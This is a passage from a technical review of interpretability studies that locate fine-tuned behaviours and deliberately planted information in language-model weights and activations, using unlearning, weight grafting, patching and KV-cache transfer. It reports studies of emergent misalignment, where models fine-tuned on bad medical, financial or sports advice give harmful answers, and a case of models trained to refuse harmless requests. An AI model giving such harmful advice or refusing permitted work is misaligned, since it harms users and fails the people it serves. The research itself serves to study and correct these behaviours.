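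Four unlearning methods did no better when restricted to the vectors that held the information than when restricted to an equal number of other vectors. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score for forgetting and retention was 0.619 for the vectors that held the information and 0.625 for the others. Over five runs each, no difference was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). Lee and colleagues also trained each set of vectors to reproduce the model's MLP outputs from before it learned the extra questions. The other vectors could do this about as well as those that held the information.

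Unlike researchers editing GPT-J, Lee and colleagues knew which weights had learned the information. Editing those weights still suppressed it no better than editing other weights. So whether an edit succeeds can be a poor guide to where information is stored, even when it is stored in only a small part of the network. But they measured success mainly by the models' outputs, so their results don't show that both kinds of edit erased the information.

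In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in known weights and then tried to recover its location. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, divided the people into six groups, and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights, drawn at random from most of the model. Training on text about a person could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. After doing this in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups.

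Precision here is the chance that a random planted weight showed more sign of editing than a random weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing unlearning methods scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. An "oracle" that could edit only the planted weights scored 0.915. Judged by the models' answers, though, the best existing method, SimNPO, suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle.

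The models differed once Boglioni and colleagues had fine-tuned them on other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times, with the oracle leaking the fewest email addresses. This supports the idea that many parts of a network can suppress an answer but fewer can erase the information behind it. That idea would also reconcile the result with that of Lee and colleagues.

The evidence for that idea is still limited. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location wasn't the only difference. A fairer test would apply the oracle's objective to an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did with theirs, and then attempt recovery.

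The low precision scores are also weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. The planted weights were scattered at random, so they made up about the same share of every layer. A method that correctly identified the most important layers would still score about 0.5 unless it could also pick out individual weights within those layers.

### Checking localisation methods against known answers

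Planting can also test the methods that search for a location. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) describes two benchmarks that Chang, Thomason and Jia built for memorised text. In the injection benchmark, they fine-tuned a small set of a model's weights to memorise new text, then checked whether localisation methods could find those weights. In the deletion benchmark, they removed the neurons that each method selected for a text memorised in ordinary training, then checked whether the model forgot that text but still remembered other memorised text.

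Methods adapted from network pruning did well on both benchmarks. These learn to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model can still recite the text. In the deletion benchmark, however, no method erased one text without damaging others. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes this as a sign that neurons' functions are intertwined. The methods could find neurons that mattered for a text, but those neurons weren't specific to it. A good score on injected text therefore doesn't mean that naturally memorised text has a location of its own.

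Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For one test, they trained a small model to choose between two names using a circuit they had specified, then tested which methods could recover the circuit's connections. The best gradient-based approximation reached an AUROC of 0.81. Patching the connections one at a time, which measures each effect exactly, reached only 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. They had used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also note that the effects of single connections may not predict the effects of many together.

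In the benchmark's other part, the researchers hypothesise that a model computes some variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and test how well each method finds the part of an activation vector that represents it. The score is interchange accuracy, as in distributed alignment search. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers, in percent. "Entries" means the individual numbers in the activation vector.

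| Variable | Model | Alignment search | Entries | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option | Gemma 2 2B | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the correct option | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Carried digit in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
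| Carried digit in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search usually ranked first, which is unsurprising because it learns its directions from the hypothesised variable. The comparison between SAE features and raw entries is more informative because the researchers selected both with the same supervised procedure. Overall, the SAE features did no better than the raw entries they were meant to improve on.

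These tests don't have a planted answer. Nobody knows whether the models represent a carried digit, and the Gemma scores for it are at chance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods in a follow-up competition. Some of the gain may reflect variables that the models encode nonlinearly. But as Sutter and colleagues showed, a flexible enough map can make swaps succeed by computing the variable itself, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better location.

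### SAE directions that match but never activate

In a small synthetic model, a researcher can know the true features exactly. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a model to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained two SAEs on the compressed activations, one good and one deliberately poor, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and −1 that they are opposite.)

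The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but for two of them the matching latent never activated when the feature was present. Removing such a latent has no effect, so Bal calls it causally inert. The poor SAE recovered 18 features, three of them with inert latents. The inert share in the paper's abstract is much higher, up to 77%, but it comes from an earlier run and counts every feature's best match, however poor. Only one of the 17 inert matches in that run reached 0.90.

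The inert matches in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. They arose because two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, as described near the start. The SAE learned one latent for the shared direction, and a latent can only be positive or zero. It therefore activated for one feature and stayed at zero for the other, although its direction matched both apart from the sign. This explained all five inert cases in the two SAEs, so a signed similarity score would have excluded them all.

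The silent latent failed the removal test but passed a steering test for the same feature. When Bal steered along its direction with a negative sign, the missing feature appeared in the output, with very little effect on the others. Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven of 83 concepts had a match, even at a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matched latents are inert in real models.

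### How planted cases differ from ordinary training

To plant information in a chosen location, the experimenter lets only certain weights change, whereas ordinary training can change all of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to models trained in the usual way. They trained 10% of the value vectors partly because this was enough for the models to learn about as well as with full training.

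Boglioni and colleagues came closer to normal conditions by mixing the personal details with ordinary text, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. A classifier trained to detect the effects of the restricted training did only slightly better than guessing (0.485 against 0.438). The planted weights are therefore probably hard to spot, but they may still be atypical. Randomly scattered weights share no function, while ordinary training may build on mechanisms the model already has, as it seems to do with personas. Boglioni and colleagues also say that memories may not always be very localised in ordinary models.

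Natural memorisation seems to be more spread out. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes evidence that a memorised paragraph is not encoded at any single point in the model. Many different word sequences in the text can trigger parts of it, and the model fills in the rest with its general knowledge of language. It may therefore be impossible to remove the paragraph without harming that knowledge, however good the search.

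The planted cases also mostly involve facts or short texts. A broad tendency to give harmful advice differs from these, and training can produce it in more than one place. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the last 12 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, emergent misalignment still came back through the layers that could change. Confining such a behaviour to chosen weights would show that those weights can produce it, but not that ordinary training would have put it there.

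## Moving weights and activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version

When researchers plant information in a model, they know where it is because they chose the weights beforehand. After ordinary fine-tuning, nobody knows where the change is stored, but anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one set of weights from the other. Any difference in the two versions' behaviour on the same input must come from these differences in the weights, so paired models come closest to answering the source question of which weights training changed to produce a behaviour.

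Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, and most of the changes may have nothing to do with the behaviour, so subtracting one model from the other isn't enough to locate it. Researchers therefore move parts of one model into the other and measure how much of the behaviour transfers. They can move weights or activations. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the method of moving activations as cross-model activation patching.

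### A chain of three weights

A network with three weights shows how the two methods differ. Let u again be a property of the prompt, and let

s = w₁u, r = w₂s, y = w₃r

where y is 1 when the model gives bad advice. The base model has weights (0, 1, 1) and never gives bad advice. Fine-tuning raises w₁ to 1, so the fine-tuned model has weights (1, 1, 1) and gives bad advice whenever u is 1. On such a prompt, s, r and y are all 0 in the base model and all 1 in the fine-tuned one.

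Copying the activation r from the fine-tuned model into the base model reproduces the bad advice completely, even though fine-tuning did not change w₂, the weight that computes r. Copying a single weight reproduces the bad advice only when that weight is w₁, which computes s.

Now suppose the base model has weights (0, 0, 1) and fine-tuning raises the first two. The table shows the value of y in the base model, with u = 1, after each move.

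| Moved into the base model | Base weights (0, 1, 1) | Base weights (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Activation s | 1 | 0 |
| Activation r | 1 | 1 |
| Weight w₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Weight w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Weights w₁ and w₂ | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the bad advice is fully restored when both changed weights are moved into the base model, but not at all when only one is. Someone who moved them only one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Moving weights in the other direction avoids this mistake, because putting either of the base model's zeros into the fine-tuned model stops the bad advice. Two redundant routes, as in network C, would cause the opposite problem. Weight swaps, like activation patching, therefore need to be done in both directions and on groups as well as single sites.

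Real models show the asymmetry too. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, replaced a fine-tuned model's whole residual stream after one layer, at every token, with the base model's. This has the same effect as giving the fine-tuned model the base model's weights up to that layer. If the behaviour disappears, the relevant changes may all be in the earlier layers, or the later layers may also contain relevant changes but be unable to produce the behaviour from the base model's activations.

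Establishing the first explanation also requires showing that the fine-tuned model's early layers can install the behaviour in the base model. When Sharma and Trivedi tested both installing and removing behaviours, some switched at similar depths, but others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. The same asymmetry occurs in the chain with base weights (0, 0, 1), where the base model's s is enough to stop the bad advice but the fine-tuned model's s is not enough to start it.

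### Grafting a skill

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, moved individual weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task they then built a grafted model:

θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

Here θ_ft and θ_base are the fine-tuned and base weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to take from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each to take from the base model. The group kept both sets of weights fixed and used gradient descent to find a mask with very few ones that still let the combined model do the task well.

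Keeping the fine-tuned values of fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy in the experiments with more training data. That percentage understates the loss because it includes accuracy the model could get by guessing. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, which is 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy but only 91% of the improvement over guessing. The changes to the other 99.99% of the weights caused part of the model's overconfidence. Without them, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on single-sentence tasks fell from 7.5 percentage points to 2.5.

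When only a few weights were grafted, choosing those that had changed most during fine-tuning worked poorly. The size of a weight's change is easy to measure, but it is a weak guide to the weight's influence, as is the size of a feature's shift.

Earlier researchers had found that training only RoBERTa's biases, the constants added inside each layer, works nearly as well as training all its parameters. But when Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and grafted only its biases onto the base model, the skill didn't transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning had stored the skill in other weights, even though the biases could have held it.

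Whether a small region existed depended on the training method. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately, models trained on one task had no small region that worked well. Such regions reappeared when fine-tuning included a small penalty on the total movement of the weights, or when models trained on several tasks at once without the penalty. Failure to find a small region may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the skill.

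### Using the new weights at some tokens only

A mask like this applies to a weight every time the model uses it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) switched weights token by token instead. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared in a film together. They then ran the base model on sentences about those films, using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens, and checked whether the right actor was among the five most likely continuations.

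Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer nearly matched the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except these two places brought accuracy close to zero. For some models and sentence types, one of the two places was enough. Nief and colleagues conclude that the model can either add the new fact to its representation of the actor while reading the name or retrieve the fact just before answering.

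They argue that activation patching can't cleanly separate retrieving the fact from passing it on, because it overwrites what earlier layers computed. Swapping a component's weights changes how the component processes its input, but not the input itself. They used such swaps to trace most of the late retrieval in Gemma and Llama 3 to MLP blocks and the output matrices of attention blocks in the last quarter of the network. The retrieval also needed attention weights adapted to the general form of the task, though not to the particular fact.

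However, a transformer applies the same weights at every token, so the weights have no token position. The result shows at which tokens the model needs its new weights. One MLP could contribute to both routes, first at the actor's name and again at the end of the sentence.

### Patching the weights of single components

In April 2026, Sun and colleagues swapped the weights of individual attention heads and neurons to study a behaviour that has no single right next token. They compared base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas.

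To score a swap, they first needed a sign that the model was acting on the instruction. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream. This gave one candidate direction per layer. They added each to the base model and kept the direction that did most to make it follow the instruction, which they call the anchor v. The score of a model M on a prompt x is then

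F(M, x) = cos(z(x), v)

where z(x) is the residual stream at the anchor's layer and position, and cos is cosine similarity. The effect of moving component c's weights into the base model is

E(c) = average of [F(base with c from tuned) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

over the prompts. This is the normalised recovery of activation patching, with a change of weights in place of a change of prompt.

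Measuring this for every neuron took about 25 hours in the smallest model and 20 days in the largest. A gradient approximation took seconds, but its accuracy fell with model size. The approximate and exact lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 80% of their entries in the smallest model and 49% in the largest.

Sun and colleagues also copied activations between the models and scored them with the same anchor. The two methods selected mostly different components. On the capital-letters task, activation patching tended to select attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching tended to select neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests. In the chain, r is similar to the heads in that blocking it would stop the behaviour, even though its own weight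 never changed.

From this, the group proposes that changed neurons in early layers start the signal (source), heads in the middle layers collect and route it (aggregation), and neurons in later layers turn it into words (execution). To check this, they traced the inputs of the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons whose changed weights supplied them. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these neurons overlapped with the weight-patching list by 35% on average, and by 54% for the best-matching head.

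The order is plausible, but parts of the method favour it. When Sun and colleagues moved a head, they replaced its query and output weights but not its key and value weights, which several heads may share. The test would therefore miss any change that instruction tuning made to what a head reads from earlier tokens through its values. When they moved a neuron, they replaced all three sets of its weights.

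Swapping components one at a time may also underestimate the importance of components that work together. Removing a fairly small group of the early neurons could make performance collapse, even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Some of those neurons could be in the same position as w₁ and w₂ in the second chain.

A more basic limitation is that the anchor is itself a representation. E(c) measures whether new weights push the activations towards a direction the researchers extracted, so a component that helps the model follow instructions in another way would score poorly. The researchers studied only six tasks because the directions for the rest were too weak to use. When they checked the result against behaviour, moving the weights of the top 5% of components into the base model restored a substantial part of its instruction following, and components chosen by weight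 patching restored more than those chosen by activation patching. So the anchor is useful for finding influential weights, at least on tasks where a good anchor exists.

The choice of directions can greatly affect how much a transfer restores. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a base model scored 36.3% on a task where fine-tuning had greatly improved performance. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations within an interpretable subspace raised the score only to 37.3%, while copying them along a few directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Most of what the base model lacked was outside the interpretable subspace.

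### Where the gain passes and where to train

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, returned to moving activations but began with cases where the answer was known. Asiaee fine-tuned only three of the 16 attention heads in small transformers and then tried to find them. The hardest version also contained three decoys, copies of the fine-tuned heads with their output weights cut to a twentieth. The decoys' activations changed a great deal but had little effect.

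Choosing the heads whose activations had changed most gave an average Jaccard similarity of 0.48 with the true set, compared with 0.80 for choosing them by patching. Patching was better because it measured the heads' effect on the output, and the decoys had little effect.

Even in the version without decoys, the best three heads restored only 71% of the gain from fine-tuning. Asiaee had copied each head's activations before they passed through its output weights, which fine-tuning had also changed. Asiaee proves that copying the final outputs of every changed component reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. But an exact match doesn't show that the copied component changed, because in the first chain, copying r also reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, even though the component that computes r is unchanged.

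Asiaee then fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-410M on three question-answering benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe). Asiaee measured the gain from fine-tuning as the increase in the log probability of the reference answer, including the token that marks its end, and ranked 408 components (384 heads and 24 MLP blocks) by how much of that gain each restored in the base model.

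| Benchmark | Gain restored by 5 components | Gain restored by 16 | Share of gain from the end token | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34% | 69% | 6% | 2.0%, 3.5% |
| MMLU | 93% | 98% | 89% | 22.7%, 23.9% |
| PubMedQA | 103% | 102% | 60–63% | 40.4%, 54.1% |

Five components restored over 90% of the gain on MMLU and PubMedQA, but the last two columns suggest that most of that gain didn't come from knowledge. On MMLU, the model mainly learned to stop after giving a letter, and its accuracy stayed around the 25% expected from guessing. On PubMedQA, it learned to answer "yes" to 99.7% of the questions, and its score matched that of always giving the most common answer. The gain was most spread out across components on GSM8K, the one benchmark where it came almost entirely from the answer itself.

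Choosing five of the 408 components is also less selective than it sounds. When Asiaee measured components one at a time, three to five of the top five were always whole MLP blocks, and five of these blocks make up about a fifth of the model's MLPs. Because their outputs also reflect changes in earlier layers, the experiment shows where the gain passes through the model but doesn't identify the weights that produce it.

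The last experiment tested whether these locations are good places to train. Asiaee trained LoRA adapters on selected blocks of the network, with the same number of trainable parameters for each selection method. On GSM8K, the blocks chosen by patching did worst of the five methods, with an average error of 1.310. Random blocks had an average error of 1.278, and spreading the adapter over every block gave 1.227. On the other two benchmarks, the patched blocks had the lowest average error, but the margin was smaller than the variation between training runs.

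Asiaee chose the blocks by their attention heads although MLPs ranked highest, so this wasn't a fair test of the full ranking. The result still fits what Hase and colleagues found for edits and what Panigrahi and colleagues found for biases. The place that carries a trained behaviour, the place where one could train it and the place where ordinary training put it can all be different.

### Attention heads shared by misaligned models

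In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir used cross-model patching to study emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they used the average difference between layer 23 activations on misaligned and aligned answers as a target direction. They then copied the output of each earlier attention head in the fine-tuned copy into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activations in that direction.

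Of the 368 heads, three were in the top five for all three models. To test whether the top five heads affected behaviour, the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's while each misaligned model wrote its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
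|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The drops are large for financial and sports advice and smaller for medical advice, where random replacement also had some effect. Answers didn't become less coherent. But the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the rates could be quite different on other questions.

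Some of the overlap between the models may come from the method, since all three target directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. The replacement results are harder to explain this way because they were measured on newly written answers. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one misaligned model into another restored between 59% and 119% of their effect on the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers.

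None of this identifies which of fine-tuning's weight changes produced the misalignment. The base model's heads give different outputs partly because the layers before them also differ, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their method doesn't isolate the responsible updates. The heads are around the middle of the network, where Sun and colleagues would expect aggregation. Moving only these heads' LoRA updates into the base model, and then only the updates in earlier layers, would test whether the misalignment originates in these heads or whether they combine signals from earlier layers.

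### The KV cache as a route

To separate the effect of fine-tuning on reading the prompt from its effect on writing the answer, Loos and Eberle let one model read and the other write. The writing model received the other's KV cache, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones. They did this in both directions with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on 12 tasks:

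- four response conventions, which were answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer;
- four dispositions, which were misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and agreement with a user's false claims about geography;
- four capabilities, which were extracting records in the JSON data format, turning sentences into formal structures, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically.

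Giving the fine-tuned model's cache to the base model tests whether the cache is sufficient for the behaviour. Giving the base model's cache to the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own. The two answers sort the tasks into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on its cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, lower case, refusal, misalignment, agreement with false claims, reasoning (Qwen models) | Reasoning (Llama) |
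| **Cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment in Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | JSON extraction, formal structures, Georgian and Hungarian transcription |

Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the fine-tuned model's cache, while capabilities mostly required the fine-tuned weights during generation. This division is approximate, since in Qwen2.5 the fine-tuned cache produced lower-case answers only about 48% of the time, and phonetic transcription partly transferred.

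Misalignment rates were low to begin with. After training on medical advice, 7.2% of Qwen2.5's answers were misaligned, and the base model reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. When the fine-tuned models had to produce formal structures using the base model's cache for every earlier token, 17% to 41% of their outputs became endless repetition. This capability result is hard to interpret too, because some of the lost performance may come from a mismatch between the two models.

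Loos and Eberle extended the copied cache one token at a time and found that the effect jumped at a few places, especially in the system prompt, at the markers that separate chat turns, and at the last token of the prompt. These tokens were identical in every training example. They suggest that the model learns during fine-tuning to leave a signal at these tokens that works like steering and activates something the base model can already do.

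That would explain why German transferred and Georgian transcription mostly didn't, since the base model already knows German. But the division between conventions and capabilities only describes what ordinary fine-tuning puts into the cache, and a cache could hold more. Loos and Eberle cite other experiments in which researchers trained a cache directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

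Changing only the learning rate could also move a behaviour from one group to another. Qwen2.5 had been fine-tuned to answer in German. When it was given the base model's cache for all but the last prompt token, it stopped doing so if the learning rate had been 0.00001, the rate in the main experiments, or lower. At ten times that rate, 64% of its answers were still in German, and at twenty times, 86% were. The fine-tuned model's cache could still make the base model answer in German at all of these rates. Higher learning rates had therefore added a second way to produce the behaviour, which did not depend on how the model had processed the prompt.

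Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights directly, followed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. At the highest rate tested, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German only 21% of the time, although the fine-tuned model almost always did so. Higher learning rates made little difference for the capabilities.

The model stores its German habit in its weights, because only weights last from one conversation to the next. The cache holds activations, and a behaviour found "in the cache" reaches the answer through them. Suppose the model in the chain computes s while reading the prompt, and r and y while answering. Copying s through the cache transfers the behaviour, even though fine-tuning changed w₁.

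Loos and Eberle locate a capability in the weights if the fine-tuned weights have to be running while the model writes. A LoRA update applies to both prompt and answer tokens, so one changed matrix could support one behaviour by producing a signal in the cache and another by acting while the model writes. Cache patching, like swapping weights at particular tokens, shows when the new weights have their effect but not which of them are responsible.

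### What a difference between two models leaves out

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and several used LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a simple form. This restriction can affect whether a model learns a behaviour at all, as well as where it stores it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the same insecure code made it broadly misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. In the instruction-tuned model, LoRA moved the activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

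The comparison also depends on what the base model could already do. In the first chain, bad advice needs all three weights, but swaps between the two models can identify only w₁, because the other two weights are identical in both models and swapping them has no effect. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* found a real case of this in entity tracking (keeping track of the things a text mentions). The base model already had a circuit for it, and three fine-tuned versions kept that circuit working in the same way, with some added components and better results. Weight swaps could locate the improvement, but they could miss much of the circuit that made entity tracking possible.

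The same may be true of emergent misalignment if it reuses a representation of a villain that the model already had, as the work on persona features suggests. To find where the model learned to represent villains, researchers would need an earlier version that could not yet do so.
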